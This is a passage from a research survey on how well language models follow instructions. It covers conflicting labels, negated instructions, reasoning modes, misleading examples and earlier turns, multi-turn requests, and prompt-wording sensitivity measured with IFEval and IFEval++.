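Most instructions call for something a model would tend to do anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the instruction affected the response. Researchers have isolated the effect by giving models instructions that conflict with what the models learned in training.

*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested instruction following by changing the names of the answers. It used nine datasets with two possible answers each, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. In one condition, the instruction assigned the usual names or natural substitutes like "yes" and "no". Another condition used unrelated words, so that a good review was "lake" and a bad one "river". The hardest condition swapped the usual names, so the model had to write "negative" for a good review.

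The strongest models handled the unrelated words almost as well as the natural ones. Swapped names were harder, and GPT-4's average accuracy was 15.7 points lower with them than with natural names. The swapped conditions included pairs such as "0" and "1", and when the datasets' own names were swapped, GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. It must still have followed the swap on many questions, because a model that always gave the usual name would have scored far below 50 percent. On some sentiment tasks it followed the swap very well. Several smaller models scored well below chance. Asking the models to reason step by step first helped GPT-4 and ChatGPT beat chance, but a large gap remained.

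Negating an instruction, for example by asking for a wrong answer, can also create a conflict. The 2022 study *Can Large Language Models Truly Follow your Instructions?* tested this on nine benchmarks with models of up to 175 billion parameters. Within every type of model, larger versions did worse on negated instructions, including InstructGPT and models tuned specifically on negated instructions. One plausible reason is that larger models are better at finding the right answer and more inclined to give it.

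In Farajidizaji and Raina's 2026 tests, however, larger Qwen3.5 models were mostly better than smaller ones at giving a wrong answer on request, and the largest rarely failed on multiple-choice questions. These tests differed from the earlier ones and covered only one model family, but they suggest that the gap for simple reversals is now much smaller. Models can still fail when negative wording is combined with a precise requirement, as Claude Haiku 4.5's six-word sentence about Jupiter showed.

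It may be harder to change what a model means by a word. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with the word "toxic", which different organisations define differently. For a gaming site it may cover any disruptive behaviour, while a hate-speech policy may require an attack on someone's race or religion. They asked nine models to label online comments from five datasets, first with only the name of the category and then with the dataset's definition, a few examples or both. Their main measure was the rescue rate:

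$$\text{rescue rate} = P(\text{correct with the fuller prompt} \mid \text{wrong with the bare prompt})$$

The rescue rate, or the share of errors corrected, was 34.8 percent. Since there were only two possible labels, the models repeated their original wrong label in nearly two cases out of three. Errors that the models had reported with more than 90 percent confidence were corrected least often, at 20.8 percent. In a separate test, the researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, over three turns of conversation. These steps corrected only 18.7 percent of the errors.

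On average, the correct definition changed 11.3 percent of the models' labels but raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, from 80.3 to 82.0 percent. With two possible labels, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so for every 100 comments the definition must have fixed between six and seven errors and created nearly five. Most of the wrong definitions that were too narrow made the models label too few comments as toxic, and most that were too broad made them label too many. Average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent throughout, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong for the task.

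The low rescue rate probably overstates the models' resistance. Judging whether a comment is toxic is partly subjective, and the people who labelled the datasets may not have applied the written definitions consistently. One definition borrowed from another dataset gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones, at 82.6 percent. Still, Casanova and colleagues found that models did better on a task when their own account of the concept was closer to the dataset's definition. The nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how well the latest models adopt a user's definition.

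### Does reasoning training help or harm compliance?

Since late 2024, developers have released many reasoning models. Two papers from May 2025 reported losses in instruction following, even though these models can plan their replies.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompted ordinary models to reason step by step before responding. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, 13 of 14 models did worse, and Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent. The researchers read the replies and found that reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid data files, and with unusual vocabulary requirements. It hurt when it led the model to focus on content and neglect a simple rule, or to add a helpful remark that broke one, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

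Those losses came mostly from prompting models to reason step by step, and they were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 percent with its thinking mode off and 90.2 percent with it on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. *When Thinking Fails* therefore gives good evidence against adding "think step by step" to every request, but only weak evidence against reasoning models.

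Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested the training itself. They added one to three constraints to mathematics problems, such as a ban on commas or a required closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models met every constraint in only 50.7 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that reasoning was to blame, so they also took four models and trained each in several ways on mathematics. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

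| Training | Met every constraint | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitating long worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Mathematics scores rose, but compliance fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training. The losses were often small because the models had rarely complied to begin with. None of these methods rewarded a model for meeting the user's constraints, so the experiment doesn't show that better reasoning must reduce compliance.

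Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. They tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint 59.3 percent of the time, up from 43.8 percent, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. The improvement supports their explanation, though a reminder might help even when little text separates the instruction from the answer.

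A year later, Senthil Kumar (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, using models that let the user switch thinking on or off. He ran each model on the same IFEval prompts in both modes. With thinking on, five Qwen3 models scored between 0.6 and 3.5 points lower. Of four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, three scored between 1.5 and 3.3 points higher and one stayed level.

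Although these averages were small, between 10 and 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model, passed in one mode and failed in the other. Any small change to a prompt might cause some of these differences, but the effect also depended on the type of constraint. Thinking helped with requirements that call for counting or planning across the whole reply, such as a number of words or a set of highlighted sections. It hurt with requirements that one stray character can break, such as a ban on commas, text entirely in lower case or an exact closing phrase. Across the Qwen3 models, the pass rate rose by 5.3 points for the first group and fell by 8.5 for the second.

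Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt such a neat split. But when he applied the same groups to the Hunyuan models, all four improved on the first group and got worse on the second. Longer answers accounted for much of the loss on exact requirements, which shrank to about two points when he compared only replies of similar length.

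The 2026 results confirm that thinking can cause failures, but not that it makes models less compliant overall. Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning models. For example, o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o in Harada and colleagues' test with ten writing constraints. The models differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, but it shows that a reasoning model can follow explicit constraints well.

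Thinking also does not always help newer open models with small, exact operations. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests tasks such as recognising palindromes, found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off in one setting, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. These tasks measure how accurately models handle characters, not how well they comply with instructions, but many constraints depend on the same skill. A user who turns thinking on to correct a summary's length may therefore get the right number of words but also a comma they had asked the model to leave out.

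## What examples and earlier turns do, and when they override the instruction

A model predicts its reply from everything in the prompt, which can include worked examples and, in a chat, its own earlier replies. These often clarify what the user wants, but they can also conflict with the instruction, and the model may then follow them instead.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Many prompts fit more than one task. A simple formula describes how this affects the answer:

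$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the probability that the user means a particular task, and the second is the probability of the answer if that is the task. The sum runs over all the tasks the prompt could mean. The formula describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model contains a list of tasks. It is useful because it separates errors in identifying the task from errors in carrying it out.

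Suppose a user writes, "Put this date in figures: 4 March 2026." A British user would want 04/03/2026 and an American would want 03/04/2026. Suppose the model gives the day-first task a probability of 0.5, the month-first task 0.4, and everything else, such as putting the year first, 0.1, and that it writes the date correctly 90 percent of the time once the task is fixed. The probability of 04/03/2026 is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the probability of 03/04/2026 is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The British user gets the right answer less than half the time, even though the model can write dates in either order with 90 percent accuracy.

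Now the user adds two examples, "17 June 2025" with the answer "17/06/2025" and "25 January 2026" with the answer "25/01/2026". No month has the number 17 or 25, so both examples fit only the day-first task. If that task gives each example a probability of 0.9 and the alternatives give it 0.01, Bayes's rule yields

$$p(\text{day first} \mid \text{prompt with examples}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.9999$$

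The probability of the right answer doubles, from 0.45 to 0.90, although the model is no better at writing dates. An example such as "5 May 2025" with the answer "05/05/2025" would have shown that the user wanted slashes and leading zeros, but not which order they wanted, because both orders give the same answer. Adding the words "day first" to the instruction would also have settled the order.

Examples can help even when their answers are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (summarised by Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*), concluding that examples mostly show a model the kind of input, the format and the set of possible answers. A glowing film review wrongly labelled "negative" still shows that the inputs are reviews and that the reply should be one of two words. Wrongly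 answered examples probably help only when the inputs and the names of the answers already suggest the task. In the date example, reversing the day and month in the answers would define a different task. Showing the format isn't always enough either, since Lim and Lim's three correctly formatted examples barely changed average accuracy.

Lampinen (2022) argued similarly that zero-shot tests can understate what a model can do. Since a base model only continues text, it might reasonably follow a question with a blank line for someone to fill in, or, as Lampinen put it, "jokes mocking the question". A model that replies this way has misjudged the task, but it might still have been able to answer. Webson and colleagues agree that few-shot tests are probably better for finding out what a model can do, but they add that instruction tuning removes part of the problem and that researchers shouldn't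 dismiss zero-shot failures. Those failures matter most to ordinary users, who seldom supply examples.

### People given the same prompts

In 2022, Webson and Pavlick found that T0 and GPT-3 did about as well on a task with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They took this as a sign that models don't use instructions the way people do. That conclusion depended on the assumption that people would do badly with such instructions, so Webson and colleagues later tested people.

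The underlying task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The researchers varied only the text they put around the two sentences:

| Type of prompt | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | A question asking whether the first sentence justifies the second |
| Misleading | A question asking whether the second sentence is grammatical |
| Irrelevant | A remark that single-family zoning is bad for American cities |
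| Empty | Nothing |

For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentences so that the literal question and the underlying task always had opposite answers. In one item, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is called a "buck" and a female a "doe", and the second says that a female rabbit is a buck. The prompt asks whether the two sentences share many similar words. The answer to that question is yes, but the answer to the underlying task is no, because the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

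Each participant saw just one test question, followed by four control questions, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier items. The researchers excluded 93 people who had answered implausibly fast, which left 504 for the analysis. They gave the same items to T0++ (a version of T0), Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When the prompt asked whether the two sentences meant the same thing, people answered that question and so scored zero on the underlying task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100 percent on the underlying task, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60 percent, which means the models often did that task instead of answering the question in the prompt. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved most like people, but with large differences between prompts.

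With irrelevant prompts, however, people performed much like the models. When the added text was a complaint about English inflections, people scored 79 percent on the underlying task, within the models' range of 67 to 83 percent. Without a usable instruction, they too judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Doing the task despite a useless instruction is therefore normal behavior for a model, whereas ignoring a clear instruction is a fault.

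In a small pilot that added examples, each student answered 32 questions under one unchanging instruction. Eight of them were told after each answer whether it was correct, but correctness was always based on the underlying task, regardless of the instruction. A student with an instruction about paraphrasing soon noticed the mismatch and switched to the underlying task. Of those who had to judge grammar, one worked out the standard behind the feedback and wrote, "I feel like the question should be changed", while another stayed confused and scored much lower. Even without feedback, students who had to judge the grammar of one correct sentence after another began to suspect that "grammatical" also meant "true".

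Eight students are too few to show how common this is, but their behaviour helps explain why zero-shot and few-shot findings differ. Without examples, people followed a misleading instruction much more faithfully than most of the models did. With labelled examples, some people also abandoned the literal instruction, and Webson and colleagues judged that instruction-tuned models largely matched them. So departing from the wording of an instruction is not always a mistake, because examples can be good evidence that the user meant something else.

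### Earlier replies that contradict the instruction

Chat software normally sends the model the whole conversation each time the user writes, so the model's earlier replies sit in the prompt much as worked examples would. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested what happens when those replies break the user's instruction. In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers insert between 1 and 50 turns, each a trivia question and the reply "EU", presented as the model's own. They then ask a new question and check whether the model writes "USA" or "EU".

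They tested 13 models in two kinds of conversation. In the fixed-output conditions the instruction called for the same short phrase every time. The fuller tasks required a new response to each question, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French, or code in JavaScript after a series of answers in Python. These are some of the average compliance rates over all conversation lengths, in percent:

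| Model | Fixed output | Fuller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

A low average means the model stopped reliably following the instruction after few contrary replies. With fixed outputs, Gemma 3 12B complied no more than half the time after three contrary replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level after 16. Llama 3.3 70B still complied 95 percent of the time after 50, and Camassa and Shiller could not identify why.

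General ability did not explain how well models complied on the fixed-output tasks. Compliance on these tasks had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or IFBench, a test of instruction following. On the fuller tasks, both correlations were positive and the one with IFBench was close to significant, but 13 models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Unlike the fixed outputs, the fuller tasks require the model to attend to each question and give varied replies. To separate these two factors, the researchers tested three models on two more tasks. Gemma 3 27B complied 8 percent of the time when told to write "USA". It complied 20 percent of the time when it had to sort each question into science or humanities, which requires attention but gives a one-word reply, and about 41 percent when it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences on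 a set topic. Varied replies therefore seem to improve compliance more than attention to the question does, perhaps because an identical short reply is an easy pattern to copy. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and did best when its replies were short.

For some models, compliance depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87 percent of the time when the fixed output was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, but only 6 percent of the time when it had to write that the earth is flat or that it hated being helpful. A user who tried one instruction of each kind would get very different impressions of how well the model follows instructions.

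Training can make a model more resistant to contrary replies. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, complied on 4 percent of the fuller tasks after supervised instruction tuning. Training on pairs of better and worse responses then raised this to 22 percent, and a last stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks did not raise it further.

Following the earlier turns over the instruction may not always be wrong. A user who has received forty French translations without objecting may be happy with French, and one of Hermes 4 70B's reasoning traces contains this inference. Camassa and Shiller tried to remove the ambiguity by telling six models that the earlier replies were not their own. Five of the six then followed the "USA" instruction more often, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 14 to 54 percent. But Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100 to 52 percent,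 and the average effect could not be distinguished from zero. Some of the failures may therefore come from a reasonable guess about the user's wishes, but many persisted after the researchers had ruled that guess out.

Few real users would let dozens of wrong replies pass, so these percentages don't estimate how often a chat goes wrong in this way. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested something closer to normal use by having GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations from public logs. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether an earlier reply had wrongly influenced each new one, and flagged 14.3 percent of 729 replies, in 39 percent of the conversations. In one case, a user had asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later wrote, "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a setting from the first, which introduced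 a bug.

To check whether long conversations caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. Every flagged case in the three most common categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge searching for errors copied from an earlier reply could hardly find any once that reply was gone. The result still makes length alone an unlikely cause of those errors.

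### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers models' performance in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in May 2025. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming, database queries, school mathematics and summaries, and split each request into pieces. One mathematics problem says that Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150 percent, and asks for his profit. In the split version, the user first says that a friend sold his home and asks how much he made. The price, the repairs and the increase in value follow in separate messages. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

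The researchers ran each version of a request ten times on each of 15 models. Besides the average score, they calculated a best-case score, which is the 90th percentile of the ten results, and a measure of spread:

$$\text{unreliability} = \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile}$$

Average performance fell from about 90 percent when the whole request came in one message to 65 percent when it came in pieces. Relative to the original score on each task, the average loss was 39 percent. The best-case score fell by only 16 percent, but unreliability rose by 112 percent, so the best and worst runs of the same divided request were typically 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but they did it much less consistently from one conversation to the next.

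Cutting up a request also changes its wording, which could lower scores by itself. Laban and colleagues tested this by putting all the pieces into a single message as a list. The models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to lower performance.

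The conversations suggest how this happens. Models often tried to answer in full before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when the missing details arrived. In terms of the task formula, the first message leaves several tasks likely and the model picks one. Its reply then becomes part of the prompt and makes the same guess more likely in the next turn. Huang and colleagues found support for this in divided mathematics problems, where models recovered some of the lost accuracy when the software left out their earlier replies. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also attributed the loss to a breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and they reduced it by rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions.

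Laban and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in real conversations, since their simulated user never misunderstood anything or gave up. They also credited each model with its best attempt in a conversation, which favoured the divided version. But real conversations could also cause less trouble, because a user can point out a wrong assumption as soon as it appears. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of follow-up messages in real chats make sense without the earlier conversation, so the model often has nothing to piece together.

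Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, published by a separate team in September 2026 (Chen, Chen and colleagues), reported a larger drop. The team adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7 percent with the request in one message and 55.4 percent with the request in pieces. The results are only loosely comparable with the earlier study's because the team used four kinds of task instead of six and scored only the final reply. The drop also depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.6 Luna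 went from 96 to 93 percent on programming but from 94 to 43 percent on database queries.

Some of those scores may reflect the test as much as the models. Seven of the eight models scored between 36 and 43 percent on divided database queries, despite large differences in general ability. On divided requests to use software tools, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and rather old model, scored 56 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41 percent. Probably not every lost point, then, comes from a failure to keep track of the conversation.

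The study also simulated users who consider a change and then decide against it. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The simulated user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and calculated a difference of $8 instead of $6. Across the eight models, a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy on requests divided across messages from 55.4 to 47.4 percent. Two harmless questions about the same detail lowered it to 51.0 percent, so the extra conversation caused part of the drop. But when Chen and colleagues put the whole request, the suggestion and the rejection in a single message, accuracy still fell from 91.7 to 84.2 percent. Mentioning an alternative can therefore affect the answer even when the user has clearly ruled it out.

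Chen and colleagues reported averages but not the variation between repeated runs. Handa and Azad (2026) measured both in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, using ten models that answered questions with the help of a document search. Each question needed facts from several documents, and a simulated user revealed it one clue at a time. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average when the search took the whole conversation into account. Unreliability between runs rose by 47 percent, while the best runs held up fairly well. The effects are smaller than in the original study, but the pattern is the same.

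### Reasoning models

Reasoning greatly increased compliance in Camassa and Shiller's test. On the fuller tasks, it raised compliance from 57 to 92 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 4 to 60 percent for Hermes 4 70B, the only two models they tested both with and without reasoning. Even with reasoning, the models did not always follow the instruction. One Hermes trace included the conclusions that the earlier replies were wrong and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but the model then output "EU".

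Reasoning did not help in the same way when a request was spread over several turns. Laban and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and their performance dropped about as much as that of the other models. The researchers suspect that long replies are part of the reason. The reasoning models' replies were 33 percent longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with what the user had said. Both models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

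The two results are compatible. In Camassa and Shiller's test, the prompt contains the correct instruction from the start, so a model can find it by rereading the conversation. In a divided request, the model first answers before it has the information it needs, and reasoning can't recover that information.

Neither experiment shows whether good examples help or hurt a reasoning model, because Camassa and Shiller's examples all contradicted the instruction and Laban and colleagues used none. Their results suggest that a careless example, such as one in the wrong format, is less likely to mislead a model when its reasoning is on. A good example should still be useful when the instruction is ambiguous. A model asked to put 4 March 2026 in figures can't work out by thinking longer whether the user wants the British or American order, but one example with the 17th of a month would show which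 is right.

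## Why rewording a request changes the result

A model calculates token probabilities from the text of a prompt, and this calculation doesn't guarantee that two wordings that mean the same thing to a person will give the same results. The results are similar only to the extent that training has taught the model to treat the wordings alike.

A small difference in probability can be enough to change the answer. Suppose a model has written "Jupiter is the largest planet" and can now either stop or add another word. With only two options, the formula that turns scores into probabilities reduces to

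$$p(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the score for stopping minus the score for adding a word. In an invented case, "Answer using exactly five words" gives $d = 0.2$ and a probability of stopping of about 0.55. Another wording gives $d = -0.1$ and a probability of about 0.48. If the software always takes the more probable token, the model stops at five words in one case and carries on to a sixth in the other. A longer reply contains many such close calls, and every token the model adds affects the ones after it.

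This explains how a rewording can matter, but not which wording will work. Researchers have looked for a rule to predict which will, but the most natural candidates have failed.

### Length, familiarity and predictability

Some early evidence concerned layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of few-shot prompts and changed only details such as spacing, capitals and the punctuation after a heading. Over 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, and for Llama 2 13B the gap reached 76 points. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) cite a large study by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) that found significant differences in accuracy between variants of a prompt.

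Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested the reasonable guess that models do best with short prompts made of common words because they have seen more text like that. They wrote 550 zero-shot prompts by hand in parallel sets. One set contained variants of "Do you find this movie review positive?" that differed in tense, verb or a single noun. They ran the prompts on five models with up to 30 billion parameters, two of them instruction-tuned, and compared accuracy with each prompt's length and perplexity, how common its words are, and how many meanings those words have.

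Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a prompt of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Each of the four properties was related to accuracy in some cases, but often in opposite directions, and none explained accuracy in general. On one dataset about what a speaker's words imply, LLaMA 30B tended to do better with less predictable prompts and OPT 30B with more predictable ones. On the same dataset, longer prompts were associated with lower accuracy for LLaMA 30B and higher accuracy for OPT-IML 30B, an instruction-tuned version of OPT.

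Changing a single word could shift a score by more than ten points. On short film reviews, OPT 30B scored 82.9 percent when the question used "must" and 66.0 percent when it used "might". For LLaMA 30B, "must" was the worst of seven such verbs, at 75.5 percent, and "would" was the best, at 86.0. Using words familiar from a model's tuning didn't reliably improve its score. Most of the film-review instructions used to tune OPT-IML contained the word "review", yet on longer reviews the 30-billion-parameter version scored 93.1 percent with "commentary" and 88.8 with "review".

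Instruction tuning made models less sensitive to wording in some cases. Both OPT-IML models scored between 92 and 93 percent on the short reviews whichever verb the question used. But a prompt that worked well on one task often did poorly on another. With its best prompt, the smaller OPT-IML model scored 97.6 percent on the longer reviews but barely beat chance on the short ones, although both tasks asked whether a review was positive.

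These correlations don't rule out an explanation that combines several properties, and the models are old. Leidinger and colleagues, like Sclar and colleagues in their main results, also relied on probability scoring, which can give a different answer from the one a model would write.

### The objection that scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring causes much of the reported prompt sensitivity, because it can record a different answer when rewording the prompt changes only the form of the reply.

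Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the results in two ways. The first method compared answer probabilities or matched the text by fixed rules. The second used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the model's reply matched the correct answer, given the question. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

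The exception was a set of mathematics problems whose scoring program could recognise that two expressions were equal even when they looked different. Results with this program were about as stable as with the judge, which supports their argument. The instability came from crude scoring rules, not from using a program as such.

The objection weakens the older findings considerably, and it fits the earlier evidence that multiple-choice scores can shift with the answer labels alone. But when Hua and colleagues had human readers check answers, the results varied more than the averages show. One model answered 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the readers marked its answers. On 27 percent of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. An average can stay level despite this, because questions the model gets wrong under a new wording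 are offset by others it newly gets right. A stable average can therefore reassure someone choosing a model, but it doesn't assure someone asking a single question that the wording won't affect whether the answer is right.

Their judge also ignored the form of the reply, which is right for measuring accuracy. But compliance often depends on form, so such a judge can't show whether rewording affects compliance. To test that, the requests need requirements that a program can check without marking a good answer wrong.

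### IFEval and its checkers

Zhou, Lu and colleagues built the best-known set of such requirements, IFEval, at Google and described it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word limits, forbidden words, a fixed closing phrase, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas. Each type has its own checker.

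Under strict scoring, a response passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt exactly as written. This sometimes fails a response that most people would accept. If a user asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score. The software makes eight versions of the response, with and without its bold and italic marks, its first line and its last line, and counts a constraint as met if any version meets it. Loose scoring can wrongly pass a response, since deleting the first line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

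In November 2023, GPT-4 passed 76.9 percent of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3 percent under loose scoring. The gap of 2.4 points suggests that minor formatting caused few of its failures.

Zhou and colleagues recognized that a model might follow a constraint when it is phrased one way but not when it is phrased another. To vary the wording in IFEval, they had a language model rephrase the prompts and then edited the results by hand. But each request still appears in only one wording, so a model that passes it gets full credit even if it would fail a different wording of the same request.

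### Cousin prompts

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, released in December 2025, extends IFEval to close this gap. The extended benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine closely related requests, called "cousins", for each of the 541 prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Three cousins of each prompt only rephrase it. Three more add a compatible requirement that the checker does not test, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change a detail of the constraint or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words. GPT-5-mini screened the new prompts for mistakes using the checkers' code, and in a trial it caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts.

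The measure, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which a model passes all $k$ related prompts:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the model passes version $j$ of case $i$ and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the product zero, so a case with nine passes out of ten scores zero. With $k = 1$, the measure is the ordinary IFEval score.

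These are the results, in percent, for four of the 46 models the researchers tested. Each of the three middle columns covers the original prompt and its three cousins of one kind, and the last column covers all ten prompts.

| Model | IFEval | Rephrased | Requirement added | Detail changed | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
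| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10, but it was still 17.5 points below the model's IFEval score (a relative drop of 18.3 percent). Some drop is unavoidable, since passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9 percent chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in $0.959^{10}$, or about 66 percent, of cases. Its actual score was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases.

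The "rephrased" column measures the effect of wording alone. GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one of three rewordings in 5.5 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 13.2 percent. Rewording alone hurt performance least of the three kinds of change, and newer models generally handled it better. The rest of the overall drop comes from prompts that asked for something slightly different. These changes can still surprise users. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many prompts fail, although the new limit was easier to meet.

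Reliability did not simply follow the ordinary score. Gemma 3 27B came 17th of 26 open models on IFEval and seventh on reliable@10.

### Three attempted repairs

Software that could predict which wording would succeed could choose it before the model answered. The researchers tried three predictors on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' own confidence, stated on a scale from 0 to 9, scored 0.55 and 0.52. Perplexity scored 0.50 and 0.53, which agrees with Leidinger and colleagues' result from older models and a different kind of task. A small classifier that used the models' internal activations scored 0.76 for both, which is still too unreliable to depend on. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models can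 write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will work best. A prompt that a model has been asked to improve may therefore be no better than the original.

Further training helped when the training data resembled the test. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new cousins of the IFEval prompts, paired with responses from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checkers. Qwen's reliable@10 rose steadily, passing 45 percent after 200 steps, while tuning on a general set of instructions lowered it slightly. The new cousins came from the same 541 originals as the test prompts, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of requests.

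The last fix was to spend more computation on each answer. More reasoning usually improved reliability, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it hurt Qwen3-32B. Generating several responses and keeping one that passed the checker worked best. The small Qwen3-4B with three tries per prompt overtook Llama 3.3 70B with one, so the small model could often produce a compliant answer to every wording. The gains levelled off at about 12 tries. This method is practical only where a program can check whether a response complies, which no program can do for a request such as "keep it friendly".

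### One word count in ten wordings

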